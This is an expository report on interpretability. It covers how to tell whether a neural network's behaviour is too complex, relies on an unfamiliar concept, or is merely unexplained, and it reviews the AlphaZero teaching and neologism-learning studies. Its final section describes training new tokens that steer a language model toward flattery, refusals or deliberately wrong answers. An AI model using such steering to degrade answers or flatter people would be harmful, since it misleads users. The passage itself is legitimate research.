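# How to tell whether an AI behaviour is too complex, uses an unfamiliar concept, or has not yet been explained

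## In what three ways can a learned behaviour resist human understanding?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the procedure that a neural network follows. Engineers choose a design and a training method, training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good, and the finished network often does things its makers cannot explain. The explanation may be too long for a person to hold in mind, it may depend on a concept that people lack, or it may be short and ordinary but not yet found.

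### Networks, activations and features

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative values into zero. During training, a loss function measures the network's errors, and an algorithm such as gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that should reduce them. After training, the weights stay fixed. The numbers the units produce for a given input are called activations.

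A very small network makes this concrete. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 exactly when they differ. These weights do the job:

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (1, 0), the activations are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and the output is 1. For (1, 1), they are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, and the output is 0. Here it is easy to see that h₁ counts the inputs that are on and that h₂ equals 1 only when both are on.

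Researchers can rarely read large networks this way. Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the evidence that single units stand for single concepts is very weak. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction across many units. One way to find them is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the network's activations.

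A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore add two conditions from Harding's work. Removing the information must damage the network's performance, and transplanting it from another input must make the network more likely to mistake the present input for one that has the property. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes an experiment that removes information in this way. Bau and colleagues found units associated with trees in an image-generating network, set them to zero, and got pictures with fewer and fewer trees.

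A probe needs a property that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder can work without one because it learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites the activations as a combination of a few of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this method assumes that few features are active at once and that they combine linearly. The network may still represent something in another form even if the dictionary has no entry for it.

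### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation can predict every output of a network and still be wrong about how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, is how closely the intermediate values an explanation gives for each layer match the network's activations at that layer, over a given distribution of inputs.

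The explanation "count the inputs that are on, and subtract two if both are" matches the two-input network's activations as well as its outputs. A second network, which computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − x₁, 0), gives the same four answers, but one of its units responds when only the first input is on and the other when only the second is. The counting explanation correctly predicts all of the second network's outputs but wrongly describes how it computes them.

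A faithful explanation is thus an account that matches, to a stated accuracy, how the model produces the behaviour. Making an explanation both faithful and brief is hard. The full list of weights is perfectly faithful, but it does not help anyone understand the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly treat explanations as compressions that help a person understand, which excludes compressions such as zip files. "The network memorised its training data" is brief, but nobody could use it to work out a single output.

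### The three cases

A **complexity case** is a behaviour whose every faithful explanation is too long for a person to hold in mind or check, though each part may be understandable. For example, a patient reader can follow any clause of a national tax code, but nobody can remember the whole code, and what a company owes may depend on interactions among a great many clauses. In machine learning, the clearest example is a network that has learned random labels. Freiesleben notes that networks can fit pure noise perfectly, and since random labels contain no pattern, an explanation that reproduces them must more or less list them. Networks trained on real tasks are presumably less extreme, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some rely on memorised answers or on "bags of faulty heuristics". A behaviour that rests on thousands of small rules would be a complexity case even if every rule were simple.

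An **alien-concept case** is a behaviour with a short explanation that uses a reusable concept people do not have. To someone who watches football without knowing the offside rule, the assistant referee's flag seems to go up at random. Notes on where every player stood would fill pages. The concept of offside replaces those notes and also works for the next match. Image classifiers may be an example. Freiesleben cites work by Ilyas and colleagues indicating that they use predictive texture structures that humans do not. The chess program AlphaZero, whose concepts researchers have tried to teach to grandmasters, may be another.

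Rydberg's formula described the pattern of spectral lines with a single adjustable constant, but, as Boge remarks, Rydberg knew none of the concepts that Niels Bohr later used to explain it. Boge fears that neural networks will produce many similar situations. He doubts that networks have concepts in the full sense and instead describes "functional concept proxies", internal structures that function like concepts within a task but fail outside it. Such proxies are enough for an alien-concept case, because a network could succeed by using a proxy for some real, general feature of the data that no human has a concept for.

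Boge calls this prospect the Actually Smart Hans Problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Closer study showed that he was reacting to subtle cues from his trainer. Until then, his behaviour was an example of the remaining possibility, a **missing-explanation case**. Such a behaviour has a short explanation in concepts people already have, but nobody has found it yet. An everyday example is a circuit breaker that trips on certain evenings for weeks before someone notices that the heater and the kettle were on together. A machine-learning example is a classifier that seems to tell huskies from wolves but actually responds to snow in the background.

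A successful network can also lack an explanation. Boge recounts a study by Chang and colleagues of a network that classified simulated particle collisions. They suspected that it depended on the mass of a decayed particle, so they reweighted the data until mass carried no information. In one simulated theory, the network's performance fell to the level of guessing. In a second, it fell that far only when they also removed the rapidity difference, a quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons scatter. Physicists already had both concepts. The result identifies the information the network used but not the steps it took to extract it, so it is one part of a faithful explanation.

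### Why the cases look alike

Researchers with access to a network can inspect every weight, record every activation exactly and repeat any experiment, so poor measurement is not the obstacle to understanding a learned behaviour. Even so, at a given moment they may have only a long or unfaithful explanation, or none at all. In a complexity case, no short explanation exists in any vocabulary. In an alien-concept case, a short explanation exists once a new word is added to the vocabulary. In a missing-explanation case, a short explanation exists in the vocabulary researchers already use, but they have not found it. A failed search for a short explanation looks the same in all three cases, so it does not show which one applies.

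Strange mistakes are not conclusive evidence of alien concepts either. A well-known image classifier labelled a picture of a panda correctly, but after researchers added noise too faint for people to see, it labelled the picture a gibbon with greater confidence. Freiesleben counts such examples as evidence against the view that networks learn human concepts, but Boge finds it a stretch to infer that they learn alien ones. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man who had put on a little make-up, nobody would conclude that the officer had an alien concept of faces. The network may simply have learned pixel patterns that correlate imperfectly with pandas. Boge's reading seems the safer default, because a genuine alien concept should generalise, and the network fails to do so in these cases.

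Behaviours that resist understanding in more than one way are probably common. Freiesleben concludes that networks are likely to learn some human and some non-human concepts. A single behaviour could draw on both, as well as on memorised exceptions, so judging its parts separately may be more informative than judging it as a whole.

Any verdict also depends on the group of people, the date and the required accuracy. The group matters because people differ in what they know and want. Facchini and Termine (2022), in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, observe that researchers on human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something built a little like a brain could perform the same task. Most computer scientists would say the reverse. The date matters because the set of human concepts changes. Freiesleben counts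 a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and hunters of 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody now understands.

Accuracy matters because explaining the last few per cent of a behaviour can take more words than explaining all the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Vaintrob's maxim that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that choosing how to measure precision is a judgement about what matters. A short explanation may be enough for somebody who wants to steer a model roughly, even if the behaviour is still too complex for somebody who must guarantee its safety.

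A machine might use concepts that people could never understand, which would be more troubling than using concepts people just haven't learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the name "alien concepts" for those that no effort or translation could make comprehensible. This report's alien-concept case is wider, because it also includes useful concepts that people could learn but have not. We don't know whether any important concepts are of the narrower kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or none are. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say they offer no argument for it.

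### Earlier taxonomies of opacity

Researchers have long complained that "interpretability" covers too much, and the subtitle of Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes the concept as both important and slippery. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics and scale of the algorithms themselves. Only the third affects an expert with full access to a model. Complexity, unfamiliar concepts and missing explanations are subdivisions of that third kind.

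Facchini and Termine's scheme comes closer to the three cases. They define access opacity as difficulty in grasping a system's structure and functioning, and complexity is one of its causes. Semantic opacity arises when people cannot give a suitable meaning to what the system has learned or to the inferences it performs, which resembles the alien-concept case. Their third category, link opacity, concerns whether a model helps scientists understand the phenomenon it predicts, so it is more about the world than about the network. They hold that the three forms are logically independent but can influence one another, which is also what one would expect if a behaviour can combine several of the cases. Other philosophers distinguish how a network learned from what it learned, and most of the difficulty in the three cases is in understanding what it learned.

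Recent work examines the causes of opacity. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which of five common properties of such networks are sufficient for which of two kinds of opacity. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, suggest that the best strategy for making a system transparent depends on the source of its opacity. The same reasoning applies to learned behaviours, except that a missing explanation has no distinctive source in the network. It reflects the state of research, so it has no obvious place in a taxonomy of network properties.

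### What each case predicts

If the cases are distinct, they should give different results on four tests. The entries below are hypotheses, and the evidence on each test may overturn them.

| Test | Complexity case | Alien-concept case | Missing-explanation case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people learn it? | Learners master single parts but improve little on the whole behaviour | Learners improve on new cases, including some unlike those in the lessons | There is nothing to teach until someone finds the explanation; after that, learning is quick |
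| How long is the shortest faithful explanation? | Long in every vocabulary that researchers try | Long in today's vocabulary; one added concept shortens it and many other explanations too | The best known explanation is long, and a short one later turns up without any new concept |
| Does the same thing appear in other models? | Accidents of one training run do not reappear; complexity that comes from the task may | A concept that tracks a real regularity reappears in separately trained models | No firm prediction |
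| Do better tools explain it later? | Tools explain more of the parts, but the total stays long | Tools isolate a compact, reusable feature that existing words describe badly | Tools yield a short account in familiar terms |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. The teaching test assumes that the concept is learnable, so an alien concept in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's narrow sense would fail the test, and researchers could mistake it for complexity. Reappearance in other models is ambiguous by itself, because models with similar training data may share familiar concepts and even the same messy set of small rules. The predictions in the right-hand column are the weakest. A missing explanation predicts little until somebody finds it, so a researcher can always conclude that the explanation has not yet been found, and no failed search can refute that.

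## Can people be taught what the model knows?

If a behaviour has a short explanation, people who learn it should do better on cases they have never seen. The most ambitious attempt to check this was in chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), adds the puzzle counts behind the percentages.

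Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. These correspond roughly to behaviour that is too complex, behaviour that has not yet been explained, and behaviour that uses an unfamiliar concept. They set computing power aside and, for simplicity, call both of the others "superhuman knowledge". Their experiment could therefore show that AlphaZero knows something people can be taught, but it was not meant to show whether people learned a new concept or a new way to use existing ones.

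### How the researchers found concepts to teach

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and the program plays the first move of the best one it finds.

Schut and colleagues assume that the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a line that it explored and rejected. They recorded the activations after each move and solved this problem:

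minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after move t of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the same list for the rejected line, and v is a list of weights. Multiplying the activations by the weights and adding up gives each position a score, and the preferred line must score at least as high as the rejected one throughout. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. Suppose that three units have activations (5, 2, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 2, 3) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) then give scores of 5 and 1 and use only one unit. (Weights of zero would also satisfy the inequality as printed, so a working version needs some positive margin.)

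Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. The researchers also compared each preferred line with several rejected lines that branched off at different moves, which makes v less likely to reflect an accident or a mixture of ideas.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger should score about 60% against the weaker. The researchers searched two late layers of the network, where positions from AlphaZero's games varied along more independent directions than positions from grandmaster games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer). The raw board descriptions did not show this difference, so it probably does not come from AlphaZero's games having more varied positions.

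This procedure produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and patterns that fitted only one position. The researchers removed 97.6% of them by testing whether each could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. This student chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Brief training on a well-chosen concept brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of ordinary self-play to reach.

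They then checked each remaining vector for novelty by trying to rebuild it from a limited number of basic directions taken from AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number taken from human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, which implies that about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

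The discarded candidates included things the student already knew and things that were hardly concepts at all, so the 97.6% doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge nobody can learn. The human results don't show how often AlphaZero's ideas are learnable in general either, because the researchers filtered for concepts that a learner could pick up. The novelty score compares games, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could count as new.

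### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words.

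| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All (arithmetic) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal article gives the last grandmaster's final score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 points listed beside it and the 44% in the preprint both fit 7 of 16.

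All four improved, which is encouraging, but their total gain was eleven puzzles. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error for these results cannot be below about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it is probably real but less certain than the reported error suggests.

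A real gain could still have several causes. The puzzles before and after the lessons were different. Schut and colleagues assigned them at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only 12 or 16 puzzles per person, a few easy ones in the final set would matter a good deal. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answer tends to be a strange, quiet move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players at this level already look for such moves. They may be right, but settling the question would have taken a group of untaught players, and the study had no such comparison for the grandmasters, though it did for the student network.

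A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. This is a sensible way to measure whether someone has learned AlphaZero's idea, but a worse measure of chess skill, because another move may be just as strong. It also gives full credit to a player who picks the right move for the wrong reason.

It can be hard to say what the players learned. In a puzzle for one of the concepts, the natural move brings White's bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to that same square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose works a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

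Strong players already know every idea involved, including provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster found the combination useful and "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit it is not obvious what unites the concept's puzzles. They conjecture that people have fixed habits about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely. If so, at least part of this concept is a missing explanation, because it consists of known ideas used where people had not thought to use them. A new concept that has no name yet may also tie the puzzles together, but the test scores fit both readings.

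### A strategy that people could learn but almost never found

A much larger experiment with a comparison group gives a clearer case. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 participants to find profitable routes through small networks. Each link was worth between −50 and +400 points, and a player made ten moves. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected few participants to find this strategy.

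The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen contained only people, and the other fifteen had three machine players in the first generation and only people after that. The machines had practised on 1,000 networks, while the people in the first generation completed six in the five minutes they had. In later generations, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one, and watched and copied that player's moves. Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. Every network was new, so memorising a route did not help.

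One of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. It spread easily in the mixed populations. Nine of those fifteen populations kept it in every later generation, although nobody after the second generation had watched a machine. It appeared in the other six and then died out. Brinkmann and colleagues also asked players to describe their approach in writing. In each later generation of the mixed populations, 30 to 50% mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody in the human-only populations did, except after the one discovery.

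This strategy is an example of a behaviour that had not yet been explained. It takes one sentence to state, and the idea behind it is familiar to anyone who has paid for a training course or given up a pawn to launch an attack. People already had the concept, yet 599 of 600 did not apply it here and failed to find the strategy. A low rate of discovery is therefore poor evidence that a concept is alien. A better sign is how much people must learn before they can use the idea, and here a few demonstrations were enough.

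The researchers designed the task so that a known human bias would hide the answer. The experiment shows that some strategies are hard to find but easy to learn, but not how many of the puzzling things neural networks do are of this kind. In their computer simulation, machines gave a lasting benefit only when their strategy was hard for people to discover and not too hard to pass on, and when learners copied the best performers instead of random ones. A strategy could die out in a population for lack of good role models even if every member could learn it.

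A player could follow the strategy without describing it in their written answers. At least half of the players in a typical later generation did not describe it, although some of them had presumably not learned it. If people do not always put such a simple rule into words, a learner's failure to describe a harder one does not show that no words for it exist.

### When a machine's explanation helps, and when it harms

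Researchers had a standard for this kind of teaching long before AlphaZero. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) credits a 1982 paper by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, with raising the worry that people and machines may represent things differently. In 1988 Michie proposed three grades of machine learning. A weak system improves as it receives more data. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in a form people can read. An ultra-strong system also teaches people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

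The comparison at the end of that definition matters most. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write it as a difference:

E = τₑₓ − τₕ

Here τₑₓ is the average score, on new cases, of people who studied the machine's explanation, and τₕ is the same average for a separate, randomly drawn group who studied only the examples. A system counts as ultra-strong only if E is positive and a suitable statistical test supports that result. The grandmaster study instead measured the difference between the same people's scores before and after, which includes whatever they would have gained from practice or from seeing any of AlphaZero's games.

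Muggleton and colleagues made the standard more precise in 2018. According to *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), they defined a rule's comprehensibility for a given population as the average accuracy with which people in that population classify new material after briefly studying the rule and "without further sight" of it. They also measured how long people spent studying. Hiding the rule and timing the study both help to tell the cases apart. If someone can apply a rule only with the full text in front of them, the rule is probably too long to hold in mind, which is one sign that the behaviour is too complex.

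The same year, Muggleton and his co-authors gave the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, using rules from inductive logic programming, a method that learns explicit logical rules from examples. But explanations do not always help. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Lun Ai, 2020) tested people on simple two-player games. Those who studied machine-learned rules within what the study calls a "cognitive window" did significantly better than people who taught themselves, while those who studied rules outside the window did significantly worse than people with no help.

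*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) links the window to two kinds of complexity, descriptive and executional. Roughly, a rule can be too long to take in, or it can take too much mental work to carry out. The difference matters for diagnosis because learners can fail a teaching test even when the explanation is short. For example, "Follow every possible line of play to the end and choose the best move" is a complete recipe for perfect chess, but nobody can carry it out. One remedy is to let learners use pen and paper, or a computer, for the routine steps. If they then succeed, the length of the rule was not the obstacle.

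A recent trial shows how easily good material can fail to teach. Ai, Langer and colleagues taught people to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the suspect components most evenly. For example, with eight suspects, a four-four split yields one bit of information, while a one-seven split yields about 0.54 bits. The researchers used a logic-learning program to learn the strategy and large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to turn its rules into plain explanations. They then tested people on circuits and on two problems with the same structure: finding a clog in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

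The researchers analysed the results of 144 people in three groups. Forty taught themselves, 62 received explanations written by language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three problems. But among the 56 people who had done best on their first trial, those with expert explanations clearly beat the self-taught on circuits, while those with machine-written explanations did not. The researchers had not planned these subgroup comparisons and the subgroups were small, so the advantage of expert explanations needs further testing before it can be treated as a finding.

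Halving a list of suspects is an old, ordinary idea that people can certainly learn, and anyone who has played a guessing game has probably used it. Even so, the main result was that the lessons produced no measurable benefit overall. Had the strategy come from a poorly understood neural network, the same null result might have been taken as evidence that it was alien or too complex.

Explanations that seem good do not reliably teach people either. Language models used as judges rated the machine-written explanations higher than the handmade templates that had successfully taught people in earlier studies. Ai and colleagues suspect that the machine-written explanations were too wordy for the task. The language models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write better explanations, but only tests on learners could show whether they do.

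### A better teaching test

These studies suggest a better test, whose most important part is a comparison group that isn't taught the concept. One group of strong chess players would study puzzles that illustrate the concept, and another would spend the same time on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. Both groups would then solve the same final puzzles. They should benefit equally from practice and from learning that AlphaZero tends to play odd moves, so a difference between their results would be due to the concept.

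An alternative design would teach each player half of the concepts and test them on all, so that each player served as their own comparison and no separate control group was needed. But lessons on one concept might also raise scores on the others, which would hide part of the effect. Schut and colleagues found that a student network trained on one concept also improved on random positions.

Recruiting enough strong players is a practical obstacle. Suppose that untaught players solve 25% of the puzzles and taught players solve 46%, the same rates as the grandmasters before and after teaching. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 76 independent answers from each group (arithmetic). With 12 puzzles each, they would need at least seven players per group, and more in practice because answers from the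 same player tend to be similar. Weaker players are easier to recruit than 14 world champions, but their improvement could come from ordinary chess knowledge that grandmasters already have, so it would not show whether people can learn an alien concept.

The final test cases should be new, and some should look unlike the lessons. If all the lessons come from the opening, for example, the test should include endgames where the concept applies. It should also include positions that resemble the lessons but where the ordinary move is correct, because a player who has learned only to distrust ordinary moves will get these wrong.

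Where possible, researchers should score people's answers against facts, not against the model's choices. This is hard in chess, because AlphaZero evaluates positions better than any person, but it is often easy in medicine. If a network could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, researchers could score doctors trained to do the same against the patients' records, and a doctor who copied the network's mistakes would lose marks. Agreement with the network would still be worth recording, because a doctor who is right and wrong on the same photographs as the network has probably learned the same cue.

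A second test some weeks later would show whether the learning lasts. Learners could also teach new people, as each generation did in the route-finding experiment. If the idea is still intact after several rounds of human teaching, people no longer need the machine to pass it on.

Learners should also try to state the rule, and researchers should give the statement to people who have seen no examples. If those people improve, ordinary language can convey the idea. Otherwise, it may need examples or perhaps an invented word. Michie's standard describes communication from the machine to the learner, but teaching could also go both ways. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. Learners can correct a wrong idea much faster that way.

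Even an excellent score shows only that the learners' rule matches AlphaZero's behaviour. To help test whether the rule also matches what happens inside the model, researchers could suppress the direction v in AlphaZero's activations and see whether AlphaZero stops choosing the moves that the rule attributes to the concept.

If people pass this test, that is strong evidence that the behaviour is not too complex, since they have learned something compact enough to use on new material. If they can also state what they learned in familiar terms, and others can learn from their statement, the behaviour had not yet been explained and now has been. If learners do well on new cases and decoys, but even the best of them cannot express the idea in familiar terms, an alien concept becomes more likely, though not certain, because people can use ordinary ideas without being able to describe them.

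If a behaviour is too complex, we expect learners to master the parts but not the whole. This result is stronger evidence of complexity if learners succeed once they have the full list of rules beside them.

If nobody improves, the lesson is the first thing to suspect, as the trial with circuits shows. The researchers may have chosen bad examples, written too much, allowed too little time or taught people who lacked the necessary background. Training a student network on the same examples can help narrow down the cause. If the network learns and people do not, the examples contain a pattern that extends to new cases, and the obstacle is more likely to be the presentation or the limits of the human learners. If the network also fails, the researchers may have had no real concept to teach.

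## Can a new word carry a model's concept to people?

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, without names for what they learned. Unnamed ideas are hard to discuss or combine with other ideas. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) see this lack of words as a general obstacle to understanding AI, and they propose coining new words, or neologisms.

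### Why existing words may not be enough

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Each has concepts that the other lacks, and even the shared ones probably differ in detail. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised top players. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move reflected a general pattern for which people had no concept. They also discuss a single unit in an OpenAI network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers named it the "sentiment neuron", but Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new label, because the familiar word encourages people to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment.

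A good new word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be reusable. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and "thing" conveys little because it applies to everything. The concept should also be just beyond what learners already know, so that they can learn it with help.

One objection is that existing words can already describe anything. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may always be possible, but reply that it may be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a definition every time, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". The test for an alien concept is then whether a new word for it would replace long descriptions in many places. A word for something people can already say in two words would fail this test.

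### Training a word and asking what it means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a method. A language model represents each word or part of a word by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word, start it with the embedding of a neutral existing word, and train only that embedding. Each training example has a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word, along with one answer that shows the desired behaviour and one that does not.

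Let r be the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, with r⁺ for the desired answer and r⁻ for the other. In the form that Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, give, training minimises:

−log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)) − log σ(βr⁺)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scaling factor. The first term falls when the desired answer gains more than the other one, and the second falls when the desired answer becomes more probable. Training can change only the new embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

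Next, the researchers ask the model for synonyms or a description of the new word, which they call self-verbalisation. The training data contain no description of the behaviour, so the answer could be made up. The researchers check it with plug-in evaluation, in which they replace the new word in a prompt with the synonym or description and measure how far the model's behaviour moves towards the training examples.

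share of gap closed = (score with the prompt − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

For example, answers from Gemma, a small open model from Google, normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for one word averaged 1.2. A description that reduced the average length of Gemma's answers to 22 sentences would close half the gap.

Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple behaviours and tested them on 100 new questions. For the long descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense its replies into one instruction.

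| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did surprisingly well on average. But although "Use the word 'like' a lot" completely describes the fourth behaviour, the instruction derived from Gemma's replies closed only 32% of the gap. A model's failure to describe a behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour uses an unfamiliar concept.

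The description for wrong answers has the opposite problem. It called for random words, strings of characters and confused or unhelpful replies. Such replies are certainly wrong, which may be why they beat the training examples. But a person who trusted the description would expect gibberish, whereas the researchers had produced the training examples by requesting factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. Passing plug-in evaluation shows that a description produces the measured effect, but not that it means the same as the word.

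Some synonyms seem to be left over from the new word's starting embedding. The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Plug-in evaluation showed that these were nearly useless. But a leftover synonym can pass the test if it happens to have the right effect. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and synonyms such as "exact" and "precise" closed 36% and 48% of the gap.

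The method also worked on five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. The concepts included references to islands and forms of the word "write". Each answer received a score from 0 to 2 that combined its use of the concept, its fluency and how well it followed the instruction. Answers scored between 1.54 and 1.91 when the prompt used the new words, between 1.72 and 1.92 when it described the concepts in ordinary English, and at most 0.4 when it did neither. These concepts are more specific than brevity or flattery, but English could already express all of them.

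### What "lack" shows

The best-known result came from an informal experiment with a word for single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its reply wrongly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "no", "lack", "absence" and "void" in the list. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though "lack" seemed an odd synonym. That is 65% of the reduction needed to reach one sentence, calculated from these averages. The same instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

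Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see them as unrelated but they cause similar behaviour in machines. Likewise, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made its responses more flattering, and asking for a "tiny" answer made them wrong more often.

"Lack" looks like an unfamiliar label for a familiar concept. People readily understand "short answer", and the researchers obtained the training examples by asking in plain English for a single sentence. It is surprising that this particular word leads to short answers. But someone who learns that *Gift* is German for poison also learns something useful, and they already had the concept of poison.

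The tendency of "lack" to shorten answers is better described as not yet explained. The model may connect brevity with absence, since a short answer can be seen as lacking content. For example, Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu consisted of three ingredients and the instruction "Repeat". This explanation is only a guess, but it does not require a new concept.

"Lack" might still mean something subtler than "short", such as a bare style that sentence counts don't measure. Researchers could test this by collecting "lack" and "short" answers of equal length and checking whether people can learn to tell them apart. If people could tell new examples apart but couldn't put the difference into words, that difference might be an alien concept.

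Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in another model, Mistral 7B. Their new word for short answers cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, while a plain English instruction cut it to 55. For a child-friendly style, the instruction did better, closing 86% of the gap against 69% for the new word. When they asked the model what the second word meant, it sometimes produced made-up words such as "poornessily", which it defined with a familiar idea, making things simple and easy to understand.

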